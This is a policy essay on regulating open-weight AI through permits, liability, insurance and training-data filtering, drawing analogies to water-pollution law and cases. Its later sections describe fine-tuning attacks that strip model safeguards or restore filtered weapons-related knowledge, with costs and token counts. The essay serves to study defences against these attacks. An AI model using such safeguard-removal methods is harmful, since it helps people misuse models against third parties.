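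For AI, the duty to register should depend on something that anyone can check in advance, such as whether someone offers a model to the public. If the duty applied only to people whose models cause harm, the regulator would have to prove the harm first.

### City stormwater and the San Francisco case

Cities need permits for their storm sewers, while builders and industrial sites usually operate under general permits. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that EPA's approach was unlikely to control stormwater pollution adequately, in part because it required so little monitoring.

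EPA can also extend the system to particular properties, as it has for some shopping centers, factories and similar sites in two Los Angeles County watersheds. Beveridge & Diamond report that in November 2025 local officials replaced a planned vote on the permit with a workshop because they had not settled questions such as whether the owner or the operator was responsible and what monitoring to require. General permits can also go out of date. EPA's industrial stormwater permit expired in February 2026, and the agency kept the old terms in force because it had not finished the new ones. A five-year permit for AI services would need a faster way to change its conditions, since new models can replace old ones within months.

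San Francisco's water permit for a sewage plant that also handles stormwater made the city responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into. On March 4, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that EPA had no authority to impose such "end-result" terms (SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). EPA must instead tell a permit holder what to do, for example by limiting discharges or requiring a specific practice.

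Justice Samuel Alito argued that a city could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still face "crushing penalties" if the water fell below standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules for San Francisco ocean discharges of polluted storm water* (2025). EPA's reading also offered no fair way to divide responsibility when several dischargers pollute the same water, according to a Federalist Society summary. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied in dissent that permit terms tied to water quality are plainly limits, and that without them EPA would have more trouble writing permits and might delay or deny them (Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025)).

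The ruling's effects are still unsettled. EPA has rewritten the water-quality terms in its draft general permit for construction sites, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes 2027 Construction General Permit for Public Comment*. But California's water boards took the position that the ruling does not apply to large cities' stormwater permits, according to a presentation by CEAC (2025), an association of county engineers.

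The ruling interprets the Clean Water Act, so it would not stop Congress from writing end-result terms into an AI law. But Alito's fairness argument is stronger for AI. If a permit required a deployer not to contribute to a rise in fraud, an honest business couldn't tell whether it was complying, because it can't see what other deployers do and nobody measures the total. Barrett's objection also applies, because a regulator that must list specific steps in a permit has to know which steps work.

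### Compulsory practices in Denmark

Denmark shows that compulsory standards can work on ordinary farms. From the early 1990s it required farmers to keep fertilizer accounts. The government sets a nitrogen allowance for each crop, and the allowances for a farm's fields add up to its quota. Farmers must also plant "catch crops", which take up leftover nitrogen after the harvest, and must have enough manure storage to avoid spreading it when crops can't use it. Officials can check a farmer's accounts against fertilizer suppliers' sales records, so they don't have to measure the runoff from each field.

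*Policies for agricultural nitrogen management* (Dalgaard et al., 2014) reports that Denmark's average nitrogen surplus, the amount added to the land minus the amount removed in crops and animal products, fell from about 170 kilograms per hectare a year to below 100 over three decades. The amount of nitrogen washing out of the fields' root zone halved. The quotas can't account for all of these reductions, since Denmark used several measures at once and farmers became more efficient.

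The quotas had a cost. From 1998 Denmark set them about 10% below the amount that would earn farmers the most. A small cut of this kind is cheap, because the last kilogram of fertilizer adds only about as much to the value of the crop as it costs to buy. Larger cuts become expensive quickly. If the value of each extra kilogram falls steadily, the loss grows with the square of the cut:

loss = k × (cut)²

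A standard that works can still lose political support if officials let its cost grow. If a 10% cut costs a farmer $10 a hectare, a 20% cut costs $40. By 2015 the cut had grown to nearly 20%, and grain growers complained of lower yields and less protein in their wheat. The government ended the reduced quotas in 2016 and moved towards more targeted rules.

The accounts depend on suppliers' records of each season's purchases. The nearest equivalent for AI would be cloud companies' records and customer checks, which would miss anyone who runs a model at home.

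### Choosing the worst sources

A regulator can make rules cheaper by applying them only where they matter most. Steep fields beside a stream usually lose more soil and phosphorus than flat ones far away, and officials can often identify them from maps and soil tests. In the example river, the forty farms had to cut their pollution by 55%, from 40 tons a year to 18. Suppose eight of the farms produce 28 of the 40 tons. Cutting pollution from those eight by 80% would remove 22.4 tons and meet the target without any change at the other 32.

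Some AI harm is just as concentrated. On Civitai, people downloaded deepfake models about 5,300 times for every account that uploaded them, so rules for uploaders would also affect a much larger number of downloaders. Targeting would help less with the few people who might attempt a catastrophe, because their location doesn't identify them.

Williams and colleagues examine how a regulator could decide which modifiers to cover. They want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to evade and don't cover too many people. No single criterion meets all four requirements. The table applies five of their suggested criteria to the stranger who made a model write fraudulent letters and published the result, and to a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own doctors.

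| A modifier is covered if … | Stranger | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| it has many employees or a large revenue | No | Yes |
| it used a great deal of computing power | No | No |
| it trained the model on dangerous material, such as data about biological weapons | No | Probably not |
| it altered the model's safeguards | Yes | Only if the fine-tuning weakened them |
| it released the model for general use | Yes | No |

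A size threshold is the usual way to spare small businesses, but here it selects the wrong one. The last two criteria work better because they depend on what the modifier did, though they are harder to check.

Williams and colleagues propose that a modifier should have duties only if two conditions are met. The original model must already have been regulated, and the modifier must have knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or have another reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large gain in dangerous skills or heavy use of computing power. They suggest that the computing threshold might start at 10% of the one for developers. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, which is lower than the one-third guideline but about 24,000 times as much as the fine-tuning job described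 earlier.

Modifiers who met this test would have to register, describe what they changed and why, and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it. For example, a modifier could show that the developer's original safety argument still held. Williams and colleagues also consider requiring modifiers to test the altered model, update its documentation, replace damaged safeguards and report incidents. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for developers, and introducing these duties on modifiers only if harm from altered models continues.

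The proposal has two gaps. First, someone who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards and never tests the result may have no reason to believe anything is wrong, so modifiers would first need a duty to run a simple test before publishing. Second, the proposal applies only if the original model is already regulated, so a large open-weight model below the training thresholds would be exempt, along with all its variants. Both gaps would matter less if regulators tested models and listed the covered ones by name.

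### Rules based on use

Lawmakers can avoid the question of who changed the model by regulating what people do with it. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An employer that adapts an open-weight model to rank applicants can also become subject to the heavier duties of a provider. The Act's exemptions for open-source AI do not remove these obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start of the rules for uses such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

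Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, put similar duties on organizations that use AI for important decisions about people. It exempted those with fewer than 50 employees from the most burdensome duties, including regular assessments of the system's effects, unless they trained the system on their own data. A small company that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its past hiring decisions would have lost the exemption. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

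Rules on the use of AI in hiring and lending can be enforced against small deployers because applicants know which organization they applied to. They can complain about it even if they have never heard of the model it used. But these rules target careless or unfair decisions by ordinary organizations, so they don't reach people who use AI to commit fraud.

Some governments have turned to criminal law to deal with deliberate abuse. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill proposed an offense covering AI models optimized to create images of child sexual abuse. Police who found such a model on a suspect's computer would not have to trace any particular image to it. The offense would not necessarily cover a general image generator that can produce the same images, because the model must be "optimized" for that purpose.

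Other laws cover sexual deepfakes themselves, whatever model made them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them without the consent of the person shown, and in 2024 South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch them. Police have to find the images before they can enforce these laws.

### A general permit for public AI services

A government could combine these methods in a general permit for anyone who offers a capable open-weight model to the public, for example through a website or an app. The regulator would publish a list of covered models, because an operator can look up a model's name but usually can't measure how much computing power went into training it. The permit would also cover modified versions of the listed models.

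As with the pesticide permit, most small operators would not have to file anything. The user numbers below are only illustrations.

| Who runs a listed model | What the permit requires |
|---|---|
| A person or business that doesn't offer it to the public | Nothing |
| A public service with fewer than 10,000 users a month | Follow the conditions |
| A larger public service, or one of any size with weakened safeguards | Follow the conditions, register and publish test results |
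| A public service that the regulator singles out as especially dangerous | Apply for an individual permit |

The conditions would require operators to take specific steps rather than achieve specific results. An operator would name the model it uses, run a standard safety test after each change, and either keep the original safeguards or replace them with others that do as well on the test. It would also have to give the public a way to report abuse, respond to reports within a set time, and tell the regulator about serious incidents.

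Many businesses should already be doing much of what a permit would require. The law firm Cooley's guidance, *Unlocking the Weights*, tells companies that run open-weight models themselves that they are responsible for access controls, monitoring, security and safeguards against inappropriate content. They may also have no developer to compensate them if they are sued over the model's output. A permit would turn some of this advice into a minimum standard. But it should not require operators to store every conversation, because that would expose many innocent users' private information to catch a few criminals.

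Breaches would be easier to find than on farms, because an inspector can pose as a customer. Suppose a service wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests. An inspector who sends 100 different ones has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.95^100), if the failures are independent. The inspector can do this remotely and repeat it every month. Dishonest operators might learn to recognize the test and refuse only those requests, so inspectors would have to vary their accounts and questions.

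Officials could also find unregistered services, because a service that wants customers has to advertise. They could search app stores and advertisements, follow up complaints, and scan the internet as SentinelLABS did. Services that admit only invited members would be much harder to find.

### Would only the law-abiding register?

Supporters can argue that a permit is worth the burden on honest people even if criminals ignore it, because honest people also cause harm, mostly through negligence. A company may release a chatbot without noticing that fine-tuning has removed its safeguards, or leave it open to strangers who use it for fraud. The people responsible generally want to obey the law and would run a test if told to. Williams makes the related point, about farms, that when a program is optional, people may conclude that its aims are not very important.

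The reply is probably right about negligence, but nobody knows how much of the total harm negligence causes. The benefit also depends on how many operators comply. Suppose negligent operators cause 40 of every 100 units of harm from public AI services, and the conditions prevent half the harm from those who comply. If 75% comply, the permit prevents 15 units (40 × 0.75 × 0.5). If only 32% comply, which is the share of feedlots with permits, it prevents about 6. Exempting small operators from the paperwork could help, since many might never learn that they had to register, but they would still need to learn about the conditions.

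A permit requirement can also help against operators who refuse to apply, because running a service without a permit would itself be an offense. If a site without a permit offered to undress people in photographs, an official could close it without first finding a victim or proving who made which image. This would work only if the official could identify the operator or get someone else to cut off the service.

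Private use would remain outside the system. The criminal who defrauded the pensioner never offered his model to the public, so he would not have needed a permit. The stranger who removed the model's safeguards and published the result would have broken a duty to register as a modifier, but a regulator could act only after identifying him.

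## Can liability or shared charges work when the source of a harm is unknown?

The criminal who defrauded the pensioner would not have needed a permit to run a model at home, but she could still sue him for her savings. Lawsuits don't require a register of users, and courts spend time only on people accused of causing harm. People who expect to pay for the damage they cause also have a reason to be careful without an official telling them how.

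That reason is stronger for some people than for others. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: whether the people who run an activity know more about its risks than a regulator does, whether they could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

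A small deployer usually knows better than any official what a model is for, which favors lawsuits. Cost can favor them too, because a court has nothing to do until somebody complains. But small deployers are hard to trace, and few could pay for serious harm. Both problems weaken the threat of a suit:

expected payment as a share of the harm = chance of a successful suit × share of the harm the deployer can pay

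If a deployer who can pay only $20,000 causes $200,000 of harm and has a 10% chance of losing a suit, the expected payment is $2,000, or 1% of the harm. If the same loss is spread over 10,000 people at $20 each, a suit is probably even less likely, because few people would hire a lawyer to recover $20.

The legal standard also affects whether deployers take precautions. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they were careless. For example, a deployer with $20,000 might run a service that has a 4% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $500 safety test might halve that chance. The test would prevent an expected $20,000 of harm. But because the deployer can pay at most $20,000, the test cuts its expected payment under strict liability only from $800 to $400, so it skips the test. Under negligence,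 the deployer runs the test because doing so shows it was careful and cuts its expected payment from $800 to nothing. If victims could find only half of such deployers, however, the saving under negligence would also drop to $400, less than the test costs.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that either liability or regulation can be the better method, and that using both is generally better than relying on one. Lawsuits could do much to prevent harm by a bank that runs an open-weight model, but very little to prevent harm by a criminal who runs one.

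### The Des Moines lawsuit

The Raccoon River supplies drinking water to 500,000 people in central Iowa (Farm Policy News, *Clean Water Act Des Moines Water Works Lawsuit Revisited*, 2017). The city's utility, Des Moines Water Works, has to remove nitrate that the river carries from farmland upstream. In March 2015 the utility sued the officials who ran ten drainage districts, rather than the farmers. The districts are public bodies that collect water from many farms, and the utility argued that they were point sources under the Clean Water Act (DTN, *Iowa Nutrients Case Dismissed*, 2017). It wanted them to get permits and repay more than $1 million in costs (Hanson, *Judge dismisses Des Moines Water Works lawsuit over nitrates*, 2017).

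This was a sensible way around the tracing problem, because sampling the water at a district's outlet is much easier than measuring what leaves each field. But in January 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court advised the federal court that state law made the districts immune from claims for damages and from court orders other than mandamus, which compels officials to carry out an existing duty (Justia's *Board of Water Works Trustees v. Sac County Board of Supervisors*).

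Two months later, federal judge Leonard Strand dismissed every claim. He held that the utility had no standing to sue, given the districts' limited status under Iowa law, and that the problem was one for the state legislature (Agri-Pulse, *Judge tosses Des Moines Water Works case*, 2017). The court never decided whether the utility could prove that nitrate from farms harmed its water (Hall, *Federal court dismisses Clean Water Act lawsuit against Iowa drainage districts*, 2017), so the case provides little evidence about whether scientists can trace diffuse pollution. The utility lost because it sued defendants who were easy to find but not legally responsible.

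### Oklahoma and the poultry companies

In 2005, Oklahoma instead sued six national poultry companies over phosphorus in the Illinois River, which flows into the state from Arkansas. The companies supply birds to contract growers, farmers who raise them and spread the litter (manure and bedding) on land as fertilizer. The district court dismissed the claims under the Clean Water Act and two other federal statutes, as well as the claim for damages, because the state had not brought the Cherokee Nation into the case for the latter. The remaining claims went to a 52-day trial that ended in early 2010, and the judge then took 13 years to decide them (Gates (2026), in *Will Oklahoma Ever Settle Its Chickensh\*t Lawsuit?*).

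In January 2023 Judge Gregory Frizzell ruled for the state on nuisance, trespass and state pollution law. He found that poultry waste was the main source of the phosphorus damaging the river, and that about 5% of the phosphorus in spread litter runs off in a typical year. He also found that the companies knew how their growers disposed of litter, and that by the late 1990s they knew or should have known how this affected the water and had a duty to stop it. Save the Illinois River's *FLASH-Ruling Today on Oklahoma Poultry Lawsuit* (2025) reproduces these findings from the later judgment. The findings cover poultry waste across the whole watershed, so the state could win without tracing the phosphorus in the river to particular fields.

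The December 2025 judgment on remedies made the companies jointly and severally liable for the cleanup, so any one of them may have to pay the whole bill and then recover the others' shares. A court-appointed official would plan and supervise the work for at least 30 years, with an initial $10 million from the companies, and growers could spread no more than two tons of litter per acre (KTLO's *Arkansas, Oklahoma leaders criticize ruling holding poultry companies liable for watershed pollution*). A monitoring team would inspect every farm at least once a year.

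Frizzell ordered $420,000 in penalties, including $160,000 from Tyson Foods. The state had asked for much more, $74 million according to Gates and more than $100 million according to Investigate Midwest's *Fact-checking claims made about Oklahoma's lawsuit against Tyson Foods* (2026).

The same month, Tyson said that it would not renew contracts with chicken farmers in the watershed (Axios' *Judge rejects Oklahoma, poultry company settlements* (2026)). Farm groups protested, and the state began negotiating to avoid the judgment, even though it had asked for most of what the judgment ordered. In July 2026 it settled with all six companies for nearly $44 million. Growers could spread within the watershed at most 40% of the litter they removed from poultry houses, falling to 20% from the fifth year, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Federal Court Enters Final Settlement Order in Historic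 Oklahoma-Poultry Industry Lawsuit*.

The settlement depends on canceling the judgment. In August the federal appeals court put the judgment on hold and asked Frizzell to reconsider. In November he again refused to cancel it (Wheeler, *Federal judge stands by ruling in Oklahoma poultry pollution lawsuit*, 2026). His reasons were that the deal lacked clear funding, adequate oversight and long-term protection against new pollution (Focal News, *Federal Judge Blocks $44 Million Poultry Pollution Settlement Over Illinois River Watershed*, 2026).

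Oklahoma made a few large suppliers answer for many small users, which is why its approach looks promising for AI. But a poultry company has a contract with each grower and can refuse to send more birds, while a developer has no such control over strangers who download its weights.

The delay would be even worse for AI. A 21-year case over a model released today would run until 2047. Gates expects less money to go to the river than the two sides have spent on lawyers, and he concludes that litigation is a poor way to handle farm pollution that crosses state lines. Still, the threat of the judgment led to an offer of money and a timetable for spreading less litter.

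### Charging everyone for the total

Economists have designed a payment that works, at least on paper, without anyone finding the source. In the best-known version, which Kathleen Segerson published in 1988, a regulator measures the total pollution in the water and sends a bill to every possible source:

each source pays t × (measured level − target)

Under an ambient charge, each source pays t for every unit of measured pollution above a target and receives t for every unit below it. When one source prevents a unit of pollution, the measured level falls by one unit and that source's own bill falls by t. It will therefore prevent every unit that costs less than t to prevent. If t equals the full damage from one more unit, the source will prevent the pollution that the public would want it to prevent, which is every unit that costs less to prevent than the damage it does.

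Splitting the damage equally among the sources removes almost all of each source's incentive to prevent harm, though it may seem fairer. Suppose that 100 deployers each cause one unit of harm, which does $10 of damage and would cost $6 to prevent. The public would gain $400 if all of them acted. If the regulator divides the total damage by 100, a deployer who spends $6 lowers its own bill by only 10 cents, so nobody acts. If the regulator instead charges every deployer $10 for each unit of total harm above a target of zero, the same $6 saves the deployer $10, so everybody acts.

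| Charge | What happens | Each deployer pays | Total collected | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Nobody acts | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Full charge | All act | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full charge | Five refuse | $50 | $5,000 | $50 |

When five people refuse to pay for prevention, the other 95 have each spent $6 on it and still owe $50. They still have a reason to keep paying for it, because anyone who stopped would save $6 but owe another $10. However, the regulator collects a hundred times the damage, nearly all of it from people who did pay for prevention.

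Segerson's charge can also include a fixed penalty that everyone pays whenever the level is above the target. A fixed penalty alone needs less money but breaks down more easily. If the penalty is $8, each deployer will spend $6 to avoid it as long as all the others do the same. Once one refuses, the rest will owe $8 whatever they do, so each saves $6 by stopping too.

### Laboratory groups and Everglades farms

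In a 2002 experiment, the economist John Spraggon had small groups of students choose how much to "pollute" for money under several such schemes. Charges that rose with the distance from the target brought the groups' totals close to it, while a fixed group fine did not. Even when the total was right, some participants cut too much and others too little, which made the reduction more expensive than necessary.

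Later experiments exposed a problem with paying groups for going below the target. When Segerson and colleagues let participants talk to one another, groups facing both the charge and the payment cut pollution far below the target to collect the money. The last reductions cost more than the damage they prevented, and the public had to pay for them, though a regulator might see the result as a success.

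Florida has tried something similar on real farms, in the sugarcane region south of Lake Okeechobee. Under a 1994 state law, farmers there pay a tax on each acre and earn credits against it when the phosphorus leaving the whole region falls by more than 25%. From 2006 to 2013 the tax was $35 an acre, and each percentage point of reduction beyond 25 lowered it by 65 cents, to a minimum of $24.89. A 40% reduction therefore saved every farmer $9.75 an acre, regardless of what that farmer had done.

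Phosphorus from the region has fallen by more than half on average, after adjusting for rainfall, but the credits don't explain much of the drop. If a farm that produces 1% of the phosphorus halves its output, the regional total falls by 0.5%, which earns the farm about 33 cents an acre. That is close to the equal split in the example, and the credit stopped growing once the reduction reached about 41%. Florida also required each farm to have a permit and adopt approved practices, which probably explains more of the drop.

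The program at least had what any ambient charge needs, which is a place to measure the total and a complete list of who should pay. Officials can sample the water at the pumps and gates where it leaves the region, and the tax rolls list the owner of every field. AI has no such measuring point, and no government has a list of deployers. If the five who refused in the example were not on the list, the other 95 would each pay $50 for harm that none of them could prevent, which would give honest deployers a good reason to stay off the list too.

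If only a few large developers paid a shared charge, a regulator could identify everyone who owed it. The charge might depend, for example, on how many AI-generated abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation finds. But that number would rise whenever the analysts searched harder, and it would include images made with models published years ago or by developers abroad. A company's bill might therefore stay the same even if it prevented every misuse of its newest model.

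### When a developer should answer for a stranger's crime

Developers are at least worth suing. Under American negligence law, the pensioner would have to show that Mistral failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Someone else's crime often relieves a defendant of liability, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord leaves a broken lock on the front door of an apartment building.

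Foreseeability might be the easier part of a negligence claim to prove. Researchers have published many ways to remove safeguards, and anyone can find the altered models online, so a developer could hardly claim to be surprised that someone removed them. But a developer can foresee misuse without being careless. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit accusing American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, and the Court held that knowing some dealers break the law did not amount to helping them. No such statute protects AI developers, so they are more exposed to negligence claims, but the victim would still have to name a precaution that a careful company would have taken.

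She would also have to show that the precaution would have prevented the harm. If five companies had published models of similar ability, Mistral could reply that the criminal would have used one of the other four. Each of the five could make the same argument.

Courts have occasionally allowed claims when nobody can tell which company's product caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer after their mothers took DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula. The women could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. For open-weight models, download counts would be a poor substitute for market share, because they are a poor guide to harm and because the models, unlike the pills, differ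 in ability and safeguards.

The pensioner faces another obstacle if someone altered the model. American product liability traditionally covers goods that reach the user without substantial change. New York's highest court applied this rule strictly in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), where a factory had cut a hole in a machine's safety gate and a worker was hurt. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder and an employee lost his hand. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable alteration, even if it is not liable for the design.

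A warning protects a supermarket employee who doesn't know that the guard matters. Similarly, a warning about a model's safeguards would help a hospital that might weaken them by accident. It would not protect the pensioner, because the person reading it would be someone who wants the safeguards gone.

Courts could hold the modifier responsible as well. Williams and colleagues suggest clarifying how tort law applies to modifiers as one alternative to regulating them. They see its main advantage as keeping any new regulation narrow, but doubt it would be enough. A modifier may know too little about the original model to judge the risk of a change, and the developer can't predict every change others will make. Holding both liable would at least give each a reason to share information with the other.

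### New liability rules in Washington and Brussels

The draft SAFE AI Act includes liability for harm to third parties, but how much this would help someone like the pensioner depends on whether it covers altered copies and financial losses. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties for violations. Penalties avoid the tracing problem, as factory permits did in 1972, because the government has to prove only that a developer broke a rule, such as a duty to test, not that a particular harm came from its model.

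The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law on defective products, covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and courts can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability for it.

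The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This clearly protects a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model, but it may not protect a company that gives weights away while selling hosting or support for the same model. Courts will probably have to decide when giving weights away counts as commercial activity. A business that builds a free model into a product it sells can't use the exclusion, so a patient injured by a medical device could sue its manufacturer even if the fault lay in the device's open-weight model.

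The Directive would not help the pensioner in any case, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not savings lost to fraud. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue for other kinds of loss, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can solve the problem of defendants who can't pay. If the law required full insurance and victims always sued successfully, the deployer in the earlier example, with $20,000 and a 4% chance of causing $1 million of harm, would face a fair premium of $40,000. A $500 test that halved the risk would cut the premium to $20,000, giving the deployer a strong reason to run it. Most people with $20,000 could not pay either premium and would have to close the service or run it uninsured. Closing would be the right outcome if the service was worth less than the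 harm it was expected to cause.

Insurance doesn't help with harm that nobody can trace, because an insurer pays only when someone proves a claim. It also doesn't cover people who ignore a requirement to buy it. Roughly one in seven American drivers is uninsured, even though every car has a license plate and police can stop it. Insurers also generally refuse to cover crimes that a customer commits on purpose.

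A requirement for large developers would be easier to enforce. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for AI developers, together with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. Insurers might then demand tests before release, much as they inspect factories. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and they have few to go by. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies.

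A catastrophe could also exceed what any insurer would cover. The nuclear industry deals with this by combining insurance with a shared charge. American operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety. Such a pool could work for a handful of AI developers because they can identify and inspect each other, as reactor operators do.

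### Would liability end open release?

A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its prices to cover the cost of lawsuits, but one that publishes weights may earn nothing from the people who download them and can't withdraw the model if the risk grows. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leading to $1 billion of damage, strict liability costs its developer an average of $1 million a year for as long as anyone uses a copy. Critics of developer liability expect companies to respond by keeping their weights private.

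They made this argument against California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is about 700,000 times the computing used in the fine-tuning job described earlier, so the developer would have remained responsible for almost every altered copy. Tyson's announcement in Oklahoma shows that companies do sometimes leave when courts make them responsible for what others do. The announcement was also a useful threat during a settlement dispute, and the July agreement would forbid the companies to drop growers in retaliation for its terms.

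Supporters of liability can answer that a release ought not to happen if its expected harm exceeds its value. But a developer that has to pay for all of the harm will also withhold some models that would have done more good than harm, because it receives little of the benefit. The te reo Māori broadcaster and the East African farmers, for example, gain from open models without paying the companies that trained them.

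Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, offers a compromise in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that Drupal's makers are responsible for how they handle security flaws, but not for a fraudulent website merely because it runs on their code. He would similarly make AI developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, businesses for what they let a model do in their products, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drunk driving, where many states hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

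The comparison favors a narrow form of liability, because a bartender can see the customer and a developer can't. A negligence rule limited to testing and release would let a careful developer publish weights without becoming liable for every harm that strangers cause with them. But testing for dangerous abilities creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use against the company, so some companies might choose not to test. To prevent this, a law could make testing compulsory and protect developers who test properly and act on the results. A victim like the pensioner would often recover nothing under such a rule, since Mistral could have tested its model carefully and still have been unable to stop the fraud.

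## Can the danger be reduced before weights are released?

Mistral controlled every copy of its model until it published the weights, but had no way to stop the fraud once strangers had the model. A rule that applies before release affects everyone who later downloads the model, including people no official could find, and the government has to check only a few companies. Water regulators have tried the same approach with detergent and fertilizer, and their results depended largely on whether users had a good substitute.

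### Detergent, lawns and fertilizer taxes

American laundry detergents of the 1960s contained large amounts of phosphate, which softens water and helps clean clothes. The phosphate went down the drain and fed algae in lakes and rivers. States and cities began to restrict it in 1971, and by about 1994 manufacturers had stopped using it in household laundry detergent across the country. Because manufacturers changed the detergent itself, nobody had to inspect how households did their laundry. David Litke of the US Geological Survey reported in 1999 that raw wastewater contained about 11 milligrams of phosphorus per liter in 1970 and about 5 by the late 1990s.

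Good substitutes for phosphates in detergent took years to develop. Manufacturers gave up an early substitute, NTA, in 1970 because of health concerns. The next year the Surgeon General advised people to go back to phosphates because some alternatives were caustic enough to injure children. The industry later turned to other water softeners, such as zeolites. Phosphates were harder to replace in dishwasher detergent. Spokane County in Washington state banned them there in 2008, about two years before the big brands changed their recipes. Some residents drove to Idaho to buy the old detergent because the new ones left their dishes dirty.

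In 2006 Ann Arbor, Michigan, passed an ordinance banning phosphorus on lawns, except for new lawns and soil that tested low in it. John Lehman and colleagues (2009) found 28% less phosphorus on average in Huron River samples from 2008 than in samples from 2003 to 2005. Nitrate, which the ordinance didn't restrict, did not fall similarly. The city had also been educating residents about runoff, so the ordinance may not account for the whole drop, but the same group still found lower phosphorus over three years. Most lawns in the area already had plenty of phosphorus in the soil, so gardeners lost almost nothing by using fertilizer without it.

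Sweden taxed cadmium, a toxic metal in phosphate fertilizer. Suppliers could buy phosphate rock that contained less of it, and the fertilizer's cadmium content fell sharply. Farmers had no such substitute for nitrogen. Austria, Finland and Sweden all taxed fertilizer in the 1980s, and the Swedish nitrogen tax added about a fifth to the price for much of the time it was in force. A 2001 review by Rougoor and colleagues estimated that fertilizer use falls by 0.1% to 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, so a 20% tax would cut use by only 2% to 10%.

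So a rule at the source works best when ordinary users will accept the replacement and can't easily get the old product. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022, met neither condition. The company had filtered most sexual images out of its training data. Users complained that it drew people badly, and many stayed with version 1.5, which they already had. Stability AI loosened the filter within two weeks.

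### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, so fine-tuning only has to undo the refusal, whereas a model that never learned the answer has to be taught it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder that is. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the data, while for others the researchers removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

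The filter began with a list of keywords. About 8% of the documents in the main phase of training contained at least two of them, and the strictest version removed all of those documents. In another version, a small language model checked the suspect documents from the final phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. This two-step filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

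The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% of the standard questions right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder test that didn't show the model a list of choices. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was no worse.

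The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models largely withstood this, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also didn't reverse the effects of filtering, although it quickly undid the other safeguards in the study. Filtering could therefore keep a hospital from accidentally weakening its model's safeguards through fine-tuning.

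It is less clear how well filtering would stop a determined attacker. The attack used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and ran for about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a longer attack would cost little. They think good text might be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A collection of truly dangerous material might also require expertise that the attacker lacks.

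Later work suggests both a weakness and a possible improvement. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. In some models they also suppressed the remaining medical knowledge by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

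| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million |

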